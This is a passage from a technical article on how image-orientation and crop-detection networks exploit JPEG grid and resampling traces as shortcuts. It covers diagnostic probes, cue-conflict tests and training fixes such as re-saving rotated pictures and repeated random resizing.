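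Vladimir Ilyash of ORTUS AI, which publishes its own image-orientation models, reported that the released model was sensitive to JPEG compression and shared a script that reproduced the problem. ORTUS AI suspected that the model relied on the tilted grid. Woehrer then resaved each rotated and cropped test picture once as a JPEG at quality 90, a change few people would notice. The model's mean error rose from 2.84° to 24.45°.

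About three quarters of the model's answers on the re-saved pictures were within 2° of a multiple of 90°. This is expected if the model reads the grid, because the last save adds a new grid parallel to the frame. If a model always answered with the multiple of 90° nearest to the true tilt, its errors would range from 0° to 45° and average 22.5°, which is close to the observed figure.

Some models were almost unaffected by the compression, which suggests that it did not raise the error simply by damaging the pictures. OAD-360, an older model by other researchers, had an error of 6.10° before the extra save and 6.09° after it. The errors of several of Woehrer's own networks also changed by only about 1° or less on the same pictures. The failure of the affected models did not depend on one compression setting. Those that Woehrer tested at quality 95 placed only 40% to 89% of their answers within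 10° of the true angle, and saving as WebP had a similar effect.

### Noise with a grid

The extra save hides one grid and adds another, but it leaves the scene in the picture. To find out whether the grid alone could drive the answer, Woehrer used a content-free probe:

1. A program generates 1,000 textures of random noise, 640 by 480 pixels, with no preferred direction.
2. It saves them as JPEGs at quality 90, 75 or 50, which gives them a block grid. Lower quality makes the seams stronger. For comparison, it also leaves the textures uncompressed.
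3. It rotates each texture by an angle θ and crops it in the same way as the photographs.
4. The model estimates the angle, and the tester counts how many estimates are within 5° of θ, ignoring differences of 90°, 180° and 270°.

The last step ignores these differences because the grid looks the same after a quarter turn. The accepted range covers 10 of every 90 degrees, so the result for a model that did not use the grid would fall within it 11.1% of the time. The table gives the results for the model whose error had risen to 24.45°.

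| Texture before rotation | Estimates within 5° of the grid's angle |
|---|---|
| No grid | 12.9% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 42.1% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 78.1% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 96.1% |

The uncompressed textures were rotated and cropped in the same way, so they contained any interpolation ripples or clues in the shape of the crop. With 1,000 textures, the standard error at chance level is about one percentage point, so 12.9% is at most weak evidence that the model used those clues. The share rose as the grid got stronger, which is hard to explain unless the model was using the grid.

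Geirhos and colleagues ruled out white noise as a test of a photograph classifier because noise has no right answer. That objection doesn't apply to the probe, which measures only whether the model's output follows the artefact, not whether the model is right about the content.

A related experiment trains networks on noise from the start, as Lin and colleagues did for mirror flips. This shows whether a network can learn something from a trace, but finding out whether a network trained on photographs has done so requires probing it after training.

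The probe can still miss a weak dependence. Woehrer's networks trained on 1,474 photographs stayed near chance on average with quality-90 textures, even though some of them lost accuracy when he re-saved the test photographs. Noise is unlike anything in the training data, and a network that uses the grid to refine an estimate from the scene may not produce a sensible estimate when there is no scene.

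### Setting the grid against the scene

In a cue-conflict test, the scene and the artefact indicate different angles. Woehrer blurred 300 test photographs to suppress their own block grids, added a new quality-75 grid offset from the scene by 20° in either direction or by 45°, and rotated the result. The tester records whether the model's answer is closer to the scene's angle or the grid's, again ignoring quarter turns.

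Suppose the scene ends up at 130° and the grid at 150°. The grid would look the same at 60°, 240° and 330°. A model that used only the scene would answer about 130°, and one that used only the grid would have to guess among the four grid angles. A model that used the scene to choose among those four would answer 150°.

The two affected models that Woehrer tested followed the grid on 97% of the pictures, whereas random answers would be closer to the grid on half of them. The models also picked the correct quadrant on about 90% of the pictures, which cannot be determined from the grid alone, so they took the coarse angle from the scene and the fine angle from the grid.

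It makes sense that the two cues play different roles. Sky and ground usually show which way up a photograph is, but the camera's own slight tilt limits how precisely they can give the rotation. The seams start exactly parallel to the frame, so the tilt does not affect them. According to Woehrer, this also explains why the median errors were below one degree.

The test favours the grid because a quality-75 grid is fairly strong and blurring removes detail from the scene. But networks that Woehrer later trained without a usable grid followed the grid in at most 6% of cases, excluding those that failed to learn the task. The blurred scenes therefore still contained enough information to find the angle.

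### Which networks learned to read the grid

Woehrer compared six kinds of output. Three are continuous and represent the angle as one number, as its cosine and sine, or as three shifted cosines. The other three divide the circle into 360 one-degree bins, and the network predicts the most likely bin. These three differ in their training target, which is a single correct bin, a smoothed label that gives some credit to neighbouring bins, or a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6°.

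The table gives the mean errors before and after the extra JPEG save for networks trained on about 83,000 photographs from COCO 2014. Each column covers one of three network designs.

| Output | ConvNeXt V2 Base | EfficientViT-B3 | MambaOut Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 63.51° → 63.55° | 11.44° → 11.74° | 59.55° → 59.69° |
| Cosine and sine | 4.45° → 4.86° | 4.96° → 5.21° | 5.20° → 5.60° |
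| Three shifted cosines | 4.88° → 5.14° | 5.04° → 5.24° | 4.68° → 5.86° |
| Bins, one correct | 3.35° → 19.39° | 4.50° → 9.42° | 4.83° → 10.52° |
| Bins, smoothed label | 4.28° → 19.73° | 4.24° → 11.01° | 3.80° → 8.27° |
| Bins, bell curve | 3.13° → 23.45° | 3.88° → 9.90° | 3.79° → 21.48° |

Error rose by at least 4.4° in every binned network and by at most 1.2° in the continuous ones. Woehrer suggests that one-degree bins reward any cue that makes an estimate accurate to within a degree, whereas the loss of a continuous output changes little once the estimate is within a degree or two.

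The explanation works well for bins with a single correct answer. Guessing evenly among all 360 bins gives a loss of log 360, or 5.89. If the scene narrows the choice to four equally likely bins, the loss is log 4, or 1.39, so identifying the correct one removes almost a quarter of the original loss. If the model instead predicts the angle's cosine and sine, an error of 2° moves the output by only 0.035 on a circle of diameter 2.

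This explanation works less well for the bell curve. If the network predicts a curve of the right shape but 2° off, the added loss is 2²/(2 × 6²), or about 0.06. That is 2% of the loss from spreading the guess evenly over the circle, so the incentive to remove the last 2° is weak here too. Yet these networks lost the most accuracy on two of the three designs. The binned networks also produced their output with a single linear layer, while the continuous ones used a small network of several layers. Woehrer acknowledges this difference, but his experiments don't separate its effect from that of the bins.

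The amount of training also mattered. After training on 1,474 photographs, ten of 48 binned networks had errors 0.6° to 1.1° higher on re-saved pictures. One of the most accurate networks saw its error more than double, from 0.48° to 1.08°, but no network collapsed. Woehrer also strengthened the grid by saving the small training set at quality 75 beforehand, but two networks with the bell-curve target still didn't learn to depend on the grid.

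The small-data networks had fewer photographs to learn from and also trained for less time. Networks with the bell-curve target went through the small set 57 times on average and the large one 64 times, so those trained on the large set processed about 60 times as many pictures in total. The study doesn't show whether the variety of the photographs or the length of training made the difference.

### Hiding the grid during training

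Woehrer's fix is to re-save every training picture as a JPEG after rotating and cropping it, and to choose the interpolation kernel at random. Re-saving hides the tilted JPEG grid under a straight one, which gives no information about the rotation.

The repaired networks had to rely on the scene, and they were almost as accurate as the old ones had seemed. With the ConvNeXt design, the bell-curve target and COCO 2017, the old network had an error of 2.97° on ordinary test pictures and 24.13° on re-saved ones, while three repaired networks averaged 3.76° on re-saved pictures. The photographs therefore contained enough information for a good estimate, but the old training method had let the network take the fine angle from the grid instead.

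The repaired networks also stayed accurate under other compression settings. With the bell-curve target, more than 95% of their predictions were within 10° of the true angle at every JPEG quality from 95 down to 50, and more than 93% were for WebP, which was not used in training.

After the repair, all but the one-number networks had errors 0.2° to 2.6° higher on pictures that had not been compressed after rotation, because such pictures differ slightly from the networks' training pictures. Woehrer therefore recommends using such a model on pictures in their stored form.

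### Checking the repair

Woehrer ran the content-free probe and the cue-conflict test on the repaired networks, along with two controls on ordinary test photographs. He set the limits for the probe and the two controls before looking at the results, so he could not adjust them to let a favourite model pass.

The first control measures how much a network gains from a tilted grid. Both versions of a photograph are first blurred in the same way to remove the original grid. One is then saved as a quality-95 JPEG before rotation, which gives it a new grid that turns with the picture. This comparison showed the large gains mentioned earlier for two of the old networks and almost none for the repaired ones. Woehrer left out the final JPEG save when testing the two old networks because it would have hidden the tilted grid.

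The other control tests for interpolation traces. It compares ordinary bilinear rotation with rotation at four times the resolution, followed by averaging down to the normal size. The second method leaves no interpolation pattern at the scale of single pixels. The share of answers within 2° of the true angle changed by between −2.1 and +2.3 percentage points. A network passed a control if the 95% interval for its gain stayed below 5 points, and every network passed both controls.

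For the probe, Woehrer added textures that went through a JPEG save after rotation, like the repaired networks' training pictures. He also used a second statistic,

ρ₄ = average of cos 4(θ̂ − θ),

where θ̂ is the model's estimate. The factor 4 makes the cosine repeat every 90°, so ρ₄ is 1 if the model always reads the grid perfectly and 0 if it ignores the grid. A network passed if the 95% interval for ρ₄ stayed below 0.20, a limit that ORTUS AI had used, and the interval for the share within 5° stayed less than 5 points above chance.

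The limit on the share is stricter than the limit on ρ₄ for a network that reads the grid only occasionally. If a network reads it perfectly on one texture in ten and otherwise answers at random, its ρ₄ is about 0.10, which passes, but 20% of its estimates are within 5° of the grid's angle, almost 9 points above chance.

Every repaired network passed on ρ₄, and 16 of the 18 trained on COCO 2014 for the main comparison also passed on the share in every condition. Two of those 16 output a single number and had errors of about 65° and 68°. They passed because they learned very little about rotation, so the checks have to be read together with a model's accuracy.

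### The networks that missed a limit

Two networks exceeded the limit on the share in several conditions. The upper ends of the intervals were 5.8 to 8.4 points above chance for a ConvNeXt network with smoothed labels, and 10.0 to 14.2 points above chance for a MambaOut network with a single correct bin. Three networks trained on COCO 2017 also exceeded the limit, each in one condition and by at most 1.5 points.

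Chance is unlikely to explain the larger misses. With 1,000 textures, a network that ignored every trace would exceed the limit about once in a thousand tests, and Woehrer's probe tested each network under seven conditions. The two networks were also the most precise of the 18 on re-saved photographs, with median errors of 0.74° and 0.33°. Woehrer could not identify what they responded to in the textures, and the controls on photographs showed no contribution to their precision from the tilted grid or interpolation.

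In Woehrer's comparison, leaving out the final JPEG save raised the errors of these two networks more than those of any other, from 3.60° to 4.86° and from 4.58° to 7.18°. Part of their precision may depend on something the final save adds, such as a slight difference in how JPEG compresses edges at different angles. Alternatively, the errors may have risen because pictures without that save are less like the networks' training pictures. Testing the networks on noise textures with and without the final save, while keeping the original grid equally strong, would help to tell these explanations apart.

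A network that passes all the checks may still use a trace that none of them tests for. Woehrer's checks cover the JPEG grid and the interpolation pattern, but forensic researchers have used other traces. *Blind Detection of Image Rotation and Angle Estimation* (2018), for example, uses the "linear pattern" mentioned earlier to detect rotation and measure its angle.

Woehrer names further limits. He changed the compression and the interpolation together, so he can't say how much each contributed to the repair. Most of the COCO results come from a single training run, and he applied the repair only to COCO. Saving a rotated picture again imitates how people store files, but it differs from photographing a scene with a tilted camera.

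### Finding and hiding the scale factor

Scaling raises the same problem, because resampling can reveal how much a picture has been enlarged or shrunk. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020) had to deal with this in *Dissecting Image Crops*, when they trained networks to detect cropped photographs. They cropped half of about 700,000 photographs to 50–90% of their width and height. One of their networks received each picture as a 224 × 149 pixel thumbnail.

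A cropped photograph has fewer pixels, so it needs less shrinking to reach thumbnail size. Van Hoorick and Vondrick report that a network can easily distinguish thumbnails made from pictures 2,048 pixels wide from those made from pictures 1,536 pixels wide, and cite earlier work by Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro. The wider pictures are shrunk by a factor of about 9.1 and the others by about 6.9. The network can tell the thumbnails apart even if the program picks the interpolation method at random, so random interpolation alone does not hide the scale factor.

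Their remedy is to resize each picture several times:

1. The program changes the picture to a random width between 1,024 and 2,048 pixels. It chooses the height separately, up to 20% above or below the value that would keep the proportions.
2. It does this three times, each time with one of five interpolation methods chosen at random.
3. It shrinks the result to 224 by 149 pixels.

The last resizing now starts from a random size unrelated to the original, so its traces carry no information about whether someone cropped the picture. Only traces from the first resizing could still reflect the original size, and the later resizings blur them and mix them with other traces.

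Van Hoorick and Vondrick then tested the remedy by shrinking photographs to the dimensions that a crop would have had, instead of cropping them. This changed the number of pixels but kept the whole scene. The thumbnail network's accuracy was 79% on real crops but fell to 50%, which is chance, on the shrunken photographs, so it no longer relied on the original size. This control is easier to interpret than noise because the network still receives an ordinary photograph.

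A shortcut can also come from the combination of two inputs. Van Hoorick and Vondrick's full model received the thumbnail and 16 patches cut from the large picture. Each patch was 96 pixels wide, so it covered more of the scene when the picture had fewer pixels. The model could have detected a crop by comparing the patches with the thumbnail, even though neither input alone gave the original size. To prevent this, they resized each picture to a random width before cutting out the patches. They also shifted the patches randomly by up to eight pixels so that the network could not use their alignment with the JPEG blocks.

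The same repeated resizing could hide the interpolation traces of scaling augmentation, but not an empty border or the changed spacing of the JPEG seams. Resizing the whole picture doesn't alter that spacing relative to the picture's size. If the seams are still visible at the end, a final JPEG save is the better remedy.

### Traces in ordinary image models

Woehrer trained his networks to find the angle, and Van Hoorick and Vondrick trained theirs to find crops. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined whether models pick up such traces without being trained to. They tested 47 models that other people had trained for general use. They processed each picture with a randomly chosen setting, so that the subject of the picture could not reveal the setting, and then trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the model's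 features.

For some models trained to match pictures with captions, the classifier picked the correct amount of resizing out of three more than 80% of the time. It did similarly well with JPEG compression. The interpolation method was harder to recover, but for the best models the classifier's accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing among four methods.

Ramos and colleagues used a variant of the content-free probe for camera properties, such as the maker. People may use certain cameras for certain subjects, so a picture's subject could reveal these properties. To prevent this, they masked the central 95% of each picture, which left too little for the models to name the object. Simple classifiers could still identify the camera's maker better than chance, in some cases more than 30% of the time with nine makers to choose from.

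A classifier of this kind shows that the features contain a trace, but not that the trace affects the model's answers. To test that, Ramos and colleagues gave each test picture the class of the most similar training pictures. In one arrangement, only the training pictures of the correct class had the same processing as the test picture. In the other, only those of the wrong classes did, so the pictures that matched on content and the pictures that matched on trace belonged to different classes. Accuracy differed most between the two arrangements for JPEG compression, followed by sharpening and resizing. The interpolation method made hardly any difference, although the linear classifier could partly recover it.

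In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by assigning each ImageNet class one of 22 combinations of JPEG quality and colour compression, and varying how many of the class's pictures received it. The JPEG setting could be predicted better from the trained network's features when compression followed the class more closely. So could resizing, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. The network's classification accuracy rose on test pictures with the same link between compression and class, and fell on ordinary ones.

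When compression was random, the features predicted the JPEG setting hardly better than chance. This result may not carry over to rotation augmentation that treats all classes alike, because a tilted grid reveals the angle by which the program has turned the scene, and a random JPEG setting carries no information about how the scene has changed. That angle may be useful to a network even if it is unrelated to the class, as the example of the telegraph poles showed.

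Stojnić and colleagues also found that in a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures, the traces were clearest in the middle layers and weaker in the deeper ones. In a network trained on pictures whose compression was strongly linked to their class, the traces became clearer from the first layer to the last. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale pictures to the training data made a network much less sensitive to traces of both processing and camera. Its accuracy on unusual test pictures also rose, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

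These methods need some adjustment for a classifier trained on rotated pictures. A content-free probe can detect a direct link between an artefact and a class, such as black corners that occur mostly in pictures of a rare class. The tester adds black corners to noise and checks whether the model predicts the rare class more often. But the probe may miss a classifier that uses the angle to undo the rotation, because noise has no content to rotate back and the corners alone favour no class.

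A cue-conflict test can detect whether a classifier uses rotation artefacts to work out the angle. The tester tilts a scene by θ and adds the corners or grid that a rotation by θ + δ would leave, with |δ| < 45°. A classifier that turns the picture back by the artefact's angle leaves the scene tilted by |δ|, so its accuracy should fall as |δ| grows and depend little on θ. A classifier that ignores the artefact should do equally well at every δ.
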